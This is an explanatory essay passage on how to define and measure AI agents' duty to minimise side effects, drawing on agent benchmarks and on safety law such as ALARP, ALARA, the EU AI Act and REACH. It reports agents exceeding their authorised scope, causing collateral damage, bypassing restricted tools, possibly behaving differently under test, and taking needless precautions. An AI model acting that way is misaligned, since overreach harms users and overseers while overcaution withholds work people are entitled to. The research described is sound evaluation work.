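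With the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the OpenHands framework changed the environment almost five times as often as the smolagents framework. Do and colleagues attribute many of OpenHands's violations to a file tool that lets the agent write even when it only needs to read. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they gave OpenHands, but not smolagents, a terminal for running system commands.

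These tests used models from 2025, which are older than current leaders such as GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often the newest agents misbehave, though the differences between frameworks may still be relevant.

### Instructions compared with tools

Do and colleagues also tested ways to reduce misbehaviour, and their results are evidence on whether it helps to tell an agent to minimise side effects. They first added written rules to the agent's instructions, including one to limit all changes strictly to what the task requires. The average misbehaviour rate rose slightly for smolagents, from 12.8% to 13.0%, and fell for OpenHands, from 18.2% to 17.0%.

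They then gave the agents five narrower tools, such as one that can replace the body of a single function but can't change the rest of the file. This reduced the averages to 10.5% for smolagents and 15.8% for OpenHands. Their full method, CODE-KIT, uses another model to select only the rules and tools relevant to each job. It reduced the averages to 6.1% and 12.3%, reductions of 52% and 32%. Both agents also failed fewer jobs. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a Qwen model, CODE-KIT reduced the averages by 12% and 32%, respectively.

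The averages give every measure the same weight, which hides some of the results. For smolagents, more than 40% of the improvement came from the questionable measure of whether the agent read the right files. Its environment violations rose from 6.5% to 7.4%, and its excessive resource use rose from 6.9% to 7.7%. OpenHands improved on both but could still bypass the new tools by using its ordinary editor or terminal.

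### Harmful success in newer models

Chen and colleagues tested more recent models, and gave each agent one attempt at each task.

| Model | Did the job | Did it and caused the chosen harm | Did it without that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
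| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

These rates are high because Chen and colleagues looked for tasks on which agents cause harm. They started with ordinary shell-scripting tasks and had AI models make the instructions vaguer or give the agent more discretion. They kept a task only if at least one of four weaker agents had completed it and caused harm. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that stronger models still make the same kinds of mistake, but it doesn't show how often they make them in everyday work. The faulty tasks affect the rates less. Even if they are 16% of the benchmark and every agent triggered a false alarm on all of them, harmful success would still average about 42%.

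The setup also discourages agents from asking the user what they meant. If an agent stops without submitting its solution, it receives an automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement. An agent that asked first, as OpenAI's Model Spec advises in unclear cases, would get this message instead of an answer, so the results are most relevant to agents that work unattended.

Jones and colleagues also searched for harmful behaviour deliberately, using AutoElicit, which can reword a request up to ten times. For most of the requests they tried, it found at least one wording that led to harm. A user who makes a request once, in their own words, is less likely to encounter such harm, but a company with millions of users will eventually receive many of the wordings that cause it.

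### How people rate collateral damage

Li and colleagues measured side effects by degree instead of counting them. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their choices, then derived eight qualities from the answers that people can rate from 1 to 5. "Side harms" is how well a plan avoids creating new harms, and "focus" is how well it addresses the problem without overreach. The other six are thoroughness, chance of success, speed, long-term prevention, communication and respect for the user's choices.

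A larger group then rated and compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from recurring. Narrow targeting mattered more in some technical settings, such as managing the energy use of cloud computers. Li and colleagues found no reliable difference between subjects in how much side harms mattered.

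This gives some support to the idea that people want agents to do no more than necessary. However, two people rated 130 of the pairs, and their choices agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.15). Li and colleagues think this reflects real differences in what people value. That may be partly true, but careless or hurried ratings would also lower the score.

Their examples also show why the number of changes can be misleading. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public channel. It deletes the message, checks who can still open the file, posts it in the correct channel and tells the people concerned. Only deleting the message would have changed less, but the accounting team would not have had the file and the affected employees would not have been told.

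### Scores that developers publish

AI companies report their own measures of side effects in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Their definitions depend more on whether an action was authorised and how severe it was than on how many changes it made. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting round controls as examples of potentially destructive actions. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take such actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

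OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. This category includes more than side effects, and the comparison shows improvement but not how much harm remains.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within scope. The model is given a difficult or impossible task and can make progress by going beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the rate of going beyond the target was 48% for Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for Astra.

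A failure rate of 0% is a strong result, but how much it shows depends on the number and variety of cases. If a model never fails in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also noted that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

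Sol's results show how much the choice of test matters. Sol exceeded its permission in nearly half of OpenAI's cases, yet it had the best rate of safe success among the four models that Chen and colleagues tested. These results are compatible because OpenAI's test gives models an incentive to exceed their permission when a task is hard or impossible, while Chen and colleagues' test uses feasible tasks with vague instructions.

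Comparing a model with an earlier one also doesn't show how close it is to the minimum. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions are substantially less common than with Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8 still caused the chosen harm in 72% of Chen and colleagues' tasks, so it may still be far from the minimum.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to companies drawing broad conclusions about alignment from flags on mundane tasks. It also argues that Sol was much worse than Anthropic's models at avoiding destructive actions and resisting malicious instructions. If so, Sol is an easy model to improve on. The objection to broad conclusions is fair for general claims about a model's character, but flags on mundane tasks are still useful evidence about mundane side effects, which are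 most of the side effects an ordinary user will encounter.

### One bug fix under three definitions

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program that adds up invoices. The agent fixes it, installs a testing package that the repair didn't need, and leaves a small test file in the project folder. The program now works. The table shows how three of the definitions apply to this run. For Li and colleagues' scale, the bug is treated as the damage to be repaired.

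| Definition | Testing package | Test file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Violation, because the task didn't require it | Violation, because nobody requested it and it is still there | Two violations |
| Chen and colleagues | No harm if it disrupts nothing | Trivial | Safe success |
| Li and colleagues | Slight overreach | Slight overreach | Perhaps 5 for side harms and 3 for focus |

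The first verdict is close to a literal reading of "minimise side effects", because the agent could have avoided both changes. The second is closer to a purposive reading, because neither change hurt anyone. Under the third, the run is acceptable but untidy, and a rater would prefer an equally good repair that left nothing behind.

Now suppose that installing the package replaces an older version that the company's payroll program needs, and payroll stops working. Do and colleagues' method would still record two violations. The run would now count as a harmful success under Chen and colleagues' definition, but their benchmark would detect it only if the hidden program for that task checked payroll. The rating for side harms would fall sharply. Jones and colleagues would probably not count the damage if the agent had not foreseen it.

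A developer could reasonably use the first definition to find habits worth correcting and the second to decide whether a version is safe to release. It should make that choice before seeing the results, as with any interpretation of the standard.

### What a score can prove about minimising

A test can show that an agent has not minimised its side effects. With CODE-KIT, the same model in the same framework left fewer unrequested files and completed more jobs, so the original agent was causing side effects it could have avoided without performing worse. The developer would need a good reason to keep the original, such as the expense of running the second model.

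Proving that an agent has minimised its side effects is much harder. As with spending, the developer would have to know the lowest achievable level, and the test would have to detect every side effect that matters. Chen and colleagues check for one harm per task, so an agent could avoid that harm, delete something else and still be counted as a safe success. Neither their benchmark nor Do and colleagues' file comparisons would detect an email that the agent sent to the wrong person.

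Totals can also mislead, because a stray test file adds as much to the total as a permanently deleted document. The developer should report each kind of side effect separately, keeping irreversible losses apart from clutter, and include the share of tasks completed.

A good average also can't settle a complaint about a single run. If an agent has deleted a customer's only copy of a contract, someone has to check whether the task required the deletion and whether the agent could have made a copy first.

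## How far a duty to minimise goes

An agent causes the fewest side effects by doing nothing, and a developer could halve its agent's side effects by having the agent decline half its work. A duty to minimise side effects therefore makes sense only alongside a duty to do the task.

Requiring the agent to finish the task still doesn't settle how careful it must be, because there is nearly always one more precaution it could take. Each precaution usually removes less risk than the one before, though it may use just as many resources. The developer needs a stopping rule, a test for when further reduction is no longer required. OpenAI's request for proportionate action suggests such a rule but doesn't specify one, whereas safety law has had to be more definite.

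### Reasonable practicability in British safety law

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two phrases as essentially equivalent in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for its new staff.

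HSE takes its test from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who was killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether securing the road's roof and sides was reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

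Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a precaution if the benefits exceed the costs. Under gross disproportion, it must adopt the precaution even if the costs somewhat exceed the benefits, and if it refuses, it has to prove that the costs are grossly disproportionate. HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

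Most cases are less obvious, and HSE has no formula for them. Some of its inspectors use a disproportion factor, the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which a company must still act. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year. Over the plant's 25-year life, preventing those deaths and injuries is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. The checklist multiplies this by a factor of 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk, and would have to justify using a smaller factor.

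A company can't avoid the duty by saying it can't afford to comply, because HSE disregards the size and finances of the business. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. A cost-benefit calculation can't justify an intolerable risk.

The duty has limits. HSE tells its staff that ALARP does not require every conceivable control or continually rising standards. It also accepts that some accidents will happen, since the risk from an activity reaches zero only when the activity stops. If a business can't exist without a hazardous process, HSE considers how to make the process safer rather than forbidding it, though it expects such cases to be rare.

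Little legal authority supports the details. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance. The factors of 2, 3 and 10 are a regulator's working estimates, so anyone who applies them to AI is adopting the method more than the specific numbers.

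### A backup step under two tests

Suppose an agent runs 100,000 times a year, and once in every 10,000 runs it destroys data worth $5,000. That is ten accidents and a loss of $50,000 a year. Backing up the data before each run would cost 90 cents a run, or $90,000 a year, and would prevent 90% of the loss, or $45,000.

The backup costs twice what it saves, so plain cost-benefit analysis rejects it. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must adopt any measure that costs up to $135,000, including the backup. The table also shows how the answer changes if accidents are half as common, or if the agent makes backups only before runs that delete or overwrite something, assuming those are a fifth of all runs and include every accident.

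| Version | Annual cost | Loss prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Plain cost-benefit | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup before every run | $90,000 | $45,000 | 2 | Reject | Adopt |
| Same, with half as many accidents | $90,000 | $22,500 | 4 | Reject | May reject |
| Backup only before risky runs | $18,000 | $45,000 | 0.4 | Adopt | Adopt |

The narrower backup passes both tests, so a developer that considers it can avoid arguing about the factor. HSE similarly counts only the costs necessary for a measure and excludes "gold plating".

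A developer would also have to be careful about using the second row to justify omitting the backup. HSE warns that some estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the error is that large, a ratio of 4 is too close to the threshold of 3 to show convincingly that the backup is unreasonable.

The result also depends on who would lose the data. HSE normally subtracts a company's own savings from the cost of a measure, and applies the disproportion factor only to the protection of people and, where relevant, the environment. By analogy, a developer that would lose only its own data has a net cost of $45,000 and nobody else to protect, so the test doesn't require the backup. If $15,000 of the prevented loss would have fallen on the developer and $30,000 on its customers, the net cost is $75,000, which is 2.5 times the customers' loss, so a factor of 3 still requires the backup.

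This seems the right way to adapt a test written for injuries and deaths. The bias towards precaution is easiest to defend when one party saves money by skipping the backup and another loses the data. A user who would both pay for the backup and bear the loss could reasonably prefer plain cost-benefit analysis.

HSE counts only costs that fall on the company with the duty. This rule suits agents badly, because a confirmation message would cost the developer almost nothing while taking up users' time. If each of the 100,000 runs interrupted someone for ten seconds, users would lose about 278 hours a year. A developer that uses the test should count those hours.

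### Good practice as the default

HSE doesn't expect companies to do such calculations for everyday hazards. Its inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, which means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. These standards may come from official codes, technical standards or guidance agreed by an industry. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), following them may be enough on its own to show that a risk is ALARP. A company that wants to use a different approach must show it is at least as safe.

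Like Kaplow's rules, recognised good practice saves companies from repeating the same analysis, but the general duty still applies to situations the practice doesn't cover. If a single accident could kill many people, or the circumstances are unusual, the company must consider what else would reduce the risk and take any further measures that are reasonably practicable.

Good practice also differs from what companies actually do. HSE warns that even a universal practice may fall short. Judge Hand held something similar about tugboats without radios. But a few unusually careful employers don't set the legal standard for the rest.

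Backing up irreplaceable files before deleting them is an obvious candidate for good practice for agents, and OpenAI already recommends that its models consider it. But HSE develops its standards in discussion with employers, trade unions and other government departments, then decides which ones satisfy the law. A precaution that one AI company recommends to its own models has had no such outside approval. A developer that cites it as good practice is relying on industry custom, so the developer should be ready to defend the precaution from first principles.

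HSE makes allowances for old equipment, because adding a safety feature to an existing factory can cost far more than designing it into a new one. This reason rarely applies to AI developers, since they can often add a software check to every copy of an agent at once.

### Radiation protection

Critics in the United States have attacked a similar duty for having no clear end. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets maximum radiation doses and also requires companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) gives the limits as 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public.

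ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to the radiation dose, however small. If that is true, reducing even a tiny dose does some good, so the model includes no dose at which to stop.

In the radiation rule ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the word "reasonably" was supposed to limit the duty to minimise. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused petitions to abolish ALARA in 2021, it explained that a company complies by taking reasonable measures, even if doses are not at a minimum and the company has not used every possible method. The NRC also publishes a money value for each unit of dose avoided. Suppose hypothetically that the value is $1,000 per person-rem (one rem received by one person). A shield that spares ten workers 0.2 rem each saves 2 person-rem, so it is worth up to $2,000.

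In July 2026, the NRC acknowledged that the duty had been hard to apply. It found that companies varied widely in how much they would spend to reduce doses, and generally went well beyond the published value. In its view, requirements that could be read as demanding continuous reductions had often operated "without a reasonable stopping point", and inspectors could enforce them inconsistently. A nuclear energy consultant quoted in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) called ALARA a "moving target".

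High spending is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies have their own reasons to reduce doses. WTOP News also reports that, according to the NRC, work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive because companies must restrict access and carry out more surveys. A company might therefore pay more than the official value per unit of dose and still save money.

The changes began on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits. The Energy Department acted first. Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* that the department had already cut mentions of ALARA by March 2026, and WTOP News reported in July that it had stopped using the principle.

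NRC announced its own proposal on 1 July 2026. The proposal would keep the existing dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires stricter measures as potential doses approach the limits (NRC, 2026). It would also let some workers exceed an annual limit if they stayed within limits covering several years. NRC still kept the linear model as a basis for regulation. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), NRC rejected a single threshold below which radiation would count as safe because the evidence did not support one. Public comments closed on 31 August, and WXXI News reported that the rule could take effect in early 2027.

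The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. They would not know whether that meant 50, 45 or 25. The comparison captures the uncertainty, but drivers already have a duty to take care as well as a speed limit, so someone who drives at 55 in thick fog can be at fault.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objects that dropping ALARA removes an incentive to maintain practices that protect people. The industry's trade association replies that companies will keep reducing doses. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, though it could not quantify every effect. Nieh expects little change at existing reactors and more benefit for designers of new ones.

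A developer could use a graded approach for agents. It could require no precautions before the agent reads a file, a backup before it overwrites one, and a person's approval before it permanently deletes a customer's records. Both the agent and an auditor could follow these rules more easily than "as low as reasonably achievable". But the developer would have no duty to look for easy improvements within each grade, and Lyman fears losing that incentive.

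### Technical feasibility in the EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development, and does not mention cost. For risks they can't eliminate, providers must add suitable controls where appropriate. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

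Read literally, this is stricter than the British test. If the backup in the earlier example were needed to control a risk under the Act, the provider would have to adopt it whether it cost $90,000 or $900,000, since it is technically feasible either way. The provider also could not stop reducing the risk once it became acceptable, because the text appears to require feasible reduction as well as an acceptable result.

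Other provisions support a less strict reading. Article 9(3) confines the duty to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance between measures. Article 8 requires providers to take account of a system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so they needn't invent new safeguards. These provisions make it plausible that cost has some role, but they don't specify how much weight it should get.

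British experience suggests that strict wording can be interpreted as something close to "reasonably practicable". Britain's regulations on major industrial accidents, which implement an EU directive, require "all necessary measures", and the Health and Safety Executive treats this as equivalent to reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the EU Court of Justice rejected a claim that Britain's "reasonably practicable" qualification breached EU law on workers' safety. Neither example settles the meaning of the AI Act, which is worded differently.

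Technical standards could make the extent of the duty clearer. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. But Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, share Pouget and colleagues' doubt that one set of thresholds can suit every kind of AI system. They want general standards to specify methods and evidence, and separate standards for each field to set thresholds. A hospital system and a recruitment system could then use the same test but have to meet different thresholds.

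Article 9 also covers less than the phrase "side effects" suggests, because it concerns only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Software that screens job applicants is usually in that category, but a general coding agent probably isn't, even if it deletes someone's photographs.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

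### Unnecessary precautions by coding agents

Agents can also be too careful. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents stop taking precautions when the available evidence shows they are unnecessary. They reviewed 18,922 real developer sessions with coding agents and identified 44 situations in which agents did needless defensive work. They then built 200 pairs of tasks from 50 software projects.

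The two tasks in a pair differ by a single fact. In one version, for example, the project shows that the agent's software could regenerate a file if something went wrong, which makes a backup pointless. The other version omits or reverses that fact. None of these facts is an instruction to leave out a check, so the agent has to draw that conclusion itself. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI each attempted every version three times, for a total of 9,600 runs.

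Even when the relevant fact was available, agents took unnecessary precautions in 24% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5, with the four OpenAI models between 18.2% and 25.5%. Agents still completed the task in 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions, so a test that checks only whether the task was completed would miss most of these cases.

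GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the study, judged which precautions were excessive. It agreed with people on 96.5% of 200 runs held back to check it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. The judge in Do and colleagues' study did much worse on environment changes. Luo and colleagues also checked GPT-5.6 Sol for systematic bias and found very little.

To measure the cost, they asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 successful runs without telling them which ones the judge had flagged.

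| Runs | Average rating out of 5 | Would accept the work as it was |
|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary precautions | 3.85 | 78% |
| Any unnecessary precautions | 2.58 | 38% |
| Minor excess | 3.05 | 52% |
| Clear excess | 2.20 | 27% |

The developers considered how hard the code would be to maintain, how long the run took and what corrections it needed. These are substantial burdens, but Luo and colleagues deliberately chose situations where the precautions had no value. So their results don't show that caution is usually wasteful, and the ratings can't reflect the occasional backup that saves a year's work.

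Agents responded much more to some facts than to others. The table shows how often they took the extra precautions with and without the fact that made those precautions unnecessary.

| What the fact established | Example | Without the fact | With the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen | Lost data can be regenerated | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone else handles the risk | Another system runs the tests | 21.8% | 20.9% |
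| How much checking is enough | A stated number of repetitions | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user accepts the risk | The user has made a final decision | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Stating how much checking was enough cut the extra work by 52 percentage points, which shows that agents usually respect a limit when given one and tend to keep going otherwise. The 78.5% doesn't measure wasted effort, since nothing in the versions without a limit ruled out the additional checks.

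Luo and colleagues connect this to an observation in risk management that reducing a risk has no natural stopping point. The NRC made much the same complaint about radiation rules. Part of the explanation may also be that agents give more weight to what a user tells them than to what they find while working. The limits on checking and the users' decisions were in the agent's instructions, whereas the other two kinds of fact were mostly in the project's files.

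### Turning the calculation into a limit for the agent

An agent can't carry out a full cost-benefit analysis before each deletion, but its developer can do the calculation in advance. Under a disproportion test, a precaution is necessary when

c ≤ k × p × e × L

Here c is the cost of the precaution, k is the disproportion factor, p is the chance of an accident, e is the share of accidents the precaution prevents, and L is the loss from one accident. For the 90-cent backup, with $5,000 at stake and a disproportion factor of 3, the agent should make the backup if the chance of an accident is at least 1 in 15,000. Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the threshold would be 1 in 5,000. The actual rate of 1 in 10,000 is between the two thresholds, so the tests give different results.

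For a folder that would cost $2 to rebuild, the same backup is necessary only when the chance of an accident is at least 1 in 6. The developer could therefore tell the agent to make one backup of files it can't rebuild and none of the rest. ParanoiaEval suggests putting that limit in the agent's instructions and saying which folders it covers. Agents often took needless precautions when they had to infer from the project's files that a failure couldn't happen.

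A fixed limit needs exceptions for surprises. An agent allowed one backup should make another if the first is unreadable. If a folder labelled temporary contains signed contracts, the agent should stop and ask.

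## Comparing the alternatives

A developer can often tell which of two actions causes fewer side effects without being able to measure them. Suppose an agent can answer a customer's question by opening one record or by copying the entire customer database. Opening one record causes fewer side effects under any sensible measure, so the developer doesn't have to choose a measure first.

Comparing options also makes the baseline less important. Suppose one way of tidying a folder destroys six files and another destroys three of those six. If a colleague was about to delete two of the three files that both methods destroy, an inaction baseline lowers the counts to four and one, but the difference is still three. This works for simple counts, but with a measure such as relative reachability, in which each further loss adds less to the penalty, the baseline would change the size of the gap and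 leave the ranking unchanged in this case.

Regulators call a documented comparison of this kind an analysis of alternatives. Courts and researchers also compare alternatives informally. In its ruling on French rail tickets, the EU court relied on the company's ability to use a gender-neutral greeting instead, and Chen and colleagues count a harm only if a careful agent could have avoided it. In those cases, a single better option was enough. Choosing is harder when one option is safer and another is cheaper, and some areas of law have procedures for making that choice.

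### The top-down method for air pollution

Under the US Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a large new source of air pollution in an area with clean air must use the best available control technology (BACT). The Act defines this as an emission limit based on the maximum reduction achievable for that plant, taking into account energy, environmental and economic impacts and other costs. It doesn't give a number, so the permitting authority, often a state agency, sets the limit case by case.

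The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends a "top-down" method for these decisions, though the Act doesn't require it. Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis* (2011), from the state's environmental regulator, lists five steps:

1. Identify all control technologies.
2. Eliminate the technically infeasible ones.
3. Rank the rest by how effectively they control pollution.
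4. Evaluate the most effective ones and document the results.
5. Select the best available control technology.

The company starts with the most effective technology in the ranking. That technology is chosen unless the company shows, and the authority agrees, that technical problems or other impacts make it unachievable for that plant. If they rule it out, they consider the next one. A company might show, for example, that it can't get natural gas to run an afterburner, or that a scrubber would produce waste more harmful than the pollution it removes.

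The method also requires a thorough search for alternatives. Michigan DEQ tells companies to search published literature, industry surveys and a national clearinghouse of earlier decisions, and to include cleaner production processes as well as equipment that removes pollution afterwards. The amount of detail should depend on how much pollution is involved.

A company can also reject a technology because its cost is far out of proportion to its benefit. In Michigan DEQ's example, improving control from 93% to 94% raises the capital cost from $2 million to $4 million and the operating cost from $500,000 to $1 million a year. This removes only another 50 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so the extra operating cost alone is $10,000 per extra ton.

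The same figures look very different as an average. If one percentage point is 50 tons, the plant would emit 5,000 tons without controls, and 94% control removes 4,700 of them. The average operating cost is then only about $213 per ton removed. To judge whether the last improvement is worthwhile, the company has to compare it with the next best option instead of with no control.

### Alaska's choice for the Red Dog Mine

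In *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a flawed top-down analysis. Cominco wanted to increase production at its zinc mine in northwest Alaska by 40%, which required more electricity from diesel generators. The best technology, selective catalytic reduction, would cut a generator's nitrogen oxide emissions by 90%. Cominco preferred a cheaper technology, Low NOx, which would cut them by 30%.

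Cominco estimated that catalytic reduction would cost $5,643 per ton removed. Using the company's data, Alaska's environmental agency calculated a cost of $1,586 to $2,279 per ton, which it considered well within the normal range. The agency's engineers noted that similar engines around the world already used the technology.

The state nevertheless chose Low NOx in its first draft permit, in May 1999. Cominco had offered to fit Low NOx to all seven generators instead of catalytic reduction to two. It claimed this would lower emissions by 396 tons a year, assuming at least one generator was usually idle. If all seven ran continuously, emissions would be 79 tons higher. On the last day for public comments, the National Park Service objected that the state couldn't count reductions from generators outside the permit, and the EPA agreed.

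Alaska dropped that argument but kept its choice. It called the cost of catalytic reduction "disproportionate" and compared the mine with a rural electricity company that would have to raise its prices by 20%. It also said that the cost threatened the mine's competitiveness, but admitted that it could not judge the effect on the mine because Cominco had refused to provide financial data. The EPA blocked the permit for the new generator.

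The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the EPA's decision by five votes to four. The majority held that the state's choice lacked evidentiary support, because the state could not rely on harm to the mine after admitting that it had no way to assess that harm, and had not explained why a cost it had accepted in May was too high in September. The majority did not hold that catalytic reduction was necessarily the right choice, and it left Alaska free to choose Low NOx again if it could assemble the evidence.

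In dissent, Justice Kennedy wrote that Alaska had followed the required procedures. He worried that a state might never finish, since a reviewer can always ask for another step to check the previous one. That is a reasonable concern about any duty to compare alternatives, but it is weaker here because the state's own argument depended on the specific figures that were missing.

A developer makes the same mistake if it rejects a safeguard as too slow without timing it. The developer needs evidence for the reason it gives, but it needn't prove that its choice is the best possible.

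### Dangerous chemicals in the European Union

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, bans certain very dangerous substances unless the European Commission authorises a particular use. If a company can't show that it adequately controls the risks, it has to show that the benefits to society outweigh them and that no suitable alternative exists. Its application must cover the risks of each alternative and whether switching is technically and economically feasible.

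In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, which can cause cancer and damage fertility. Companies valued their bright, durable colours for road markings, cranes and steel bridges. The Commission had authorised six uses in 2016, although two EU countries and Norway said they didn't use the pigments in yellow road paint. One of the EU countries had banned that use 20 years earlier.

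The authorisation applied only where the pigments' performance was necessary and no other substance could achieve it. The Commission also required companies using the pigments to send information about alternatives by June 2017. Sweden challenged the decision, and a lower EU court annulled it.

The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had not properly checked for alternatives. Limiting the permission to cases of real need merely repeated a condition the law already imposed. The request for more information showed that the Commission was still unsure, and REACH doesn't let it grant an authorisation before completing its checks. The Court did allow the Commission to accept negligible doubts after a detailed examination based on enough reliable information.

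The Commission also argued that it could choose how much loss of performance was acceptable, and that it had chosen zero. The Court replied that such a threshold would be unlawful, because REACH is meant to encourage the replacement of dangerous substances and the threshold would block it. A developer that rejects every safeguard that slows its agent at all applies a similar threshold. REACH covers some of the most dangerous chemicals, so the Court's strictness doesn't apply directly to an agent that sorts files. But "as good in every respect" is too demanding a test for an alternative when the purpose is to reduce harm.

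Under transitional rules, annulling the authorisation would have let the seller continue to market the pigments while it waited for a new decision, but without the limits in the old one. Those limits included annual caps of 2,100 tonnes of yellow and 900 tonnes of red. The Court therefore kept the flawed authorisation in force for the time being. Before removing a safeguard because it is imperfect, a developer should similarly check what the agent will do without it.

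When a suitable alternative exists but the company can't use it yet, REACH calls for a substitution plan. According to ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, the plan must list the steps needed to switch and their timing, justify them, and discuss what might delay them. A developer whose agent can't yet archive files could publish a similar plan instead of treating deletion as permanently unavoidable.

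### Doing nothing as an alternative

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and their alternatives. Government-wide regulations used to require every full environmental impact statement to include a "no-action" alternative. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those regulations in 2025, so each agency now relies on the Act and its own procedures.

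The Act itself still mentions the no-action alternative. A 2023 amendment requires agencies to study a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the project's purpose, and to analyse any negative environmental effects of not acting "in the case of a no action alternative". The wording leaves some doubt about whether every statement must include a no-action alternative.

Doing nothing rarely achieves a project's purpose, so the analysis includes it mainly for comparison. For example, an agency deciding whether to replace a leaking dam should count the damage the old dam would do if left in place. An AI agent should likewise count the harm that could follow from inaction. Leaving a shared server full destroys no files today, but the server may crash tonight and lose everyone's unsaved work.

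Also in 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how deeply to study effects and alternatives. Even before that, the Act only controlled how agencies made decisions, so an agency could describe a less harmful option and still reject it. But a developer that has to minimise side effects must give the comparison some influence over its choice.

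### Who has to prove what

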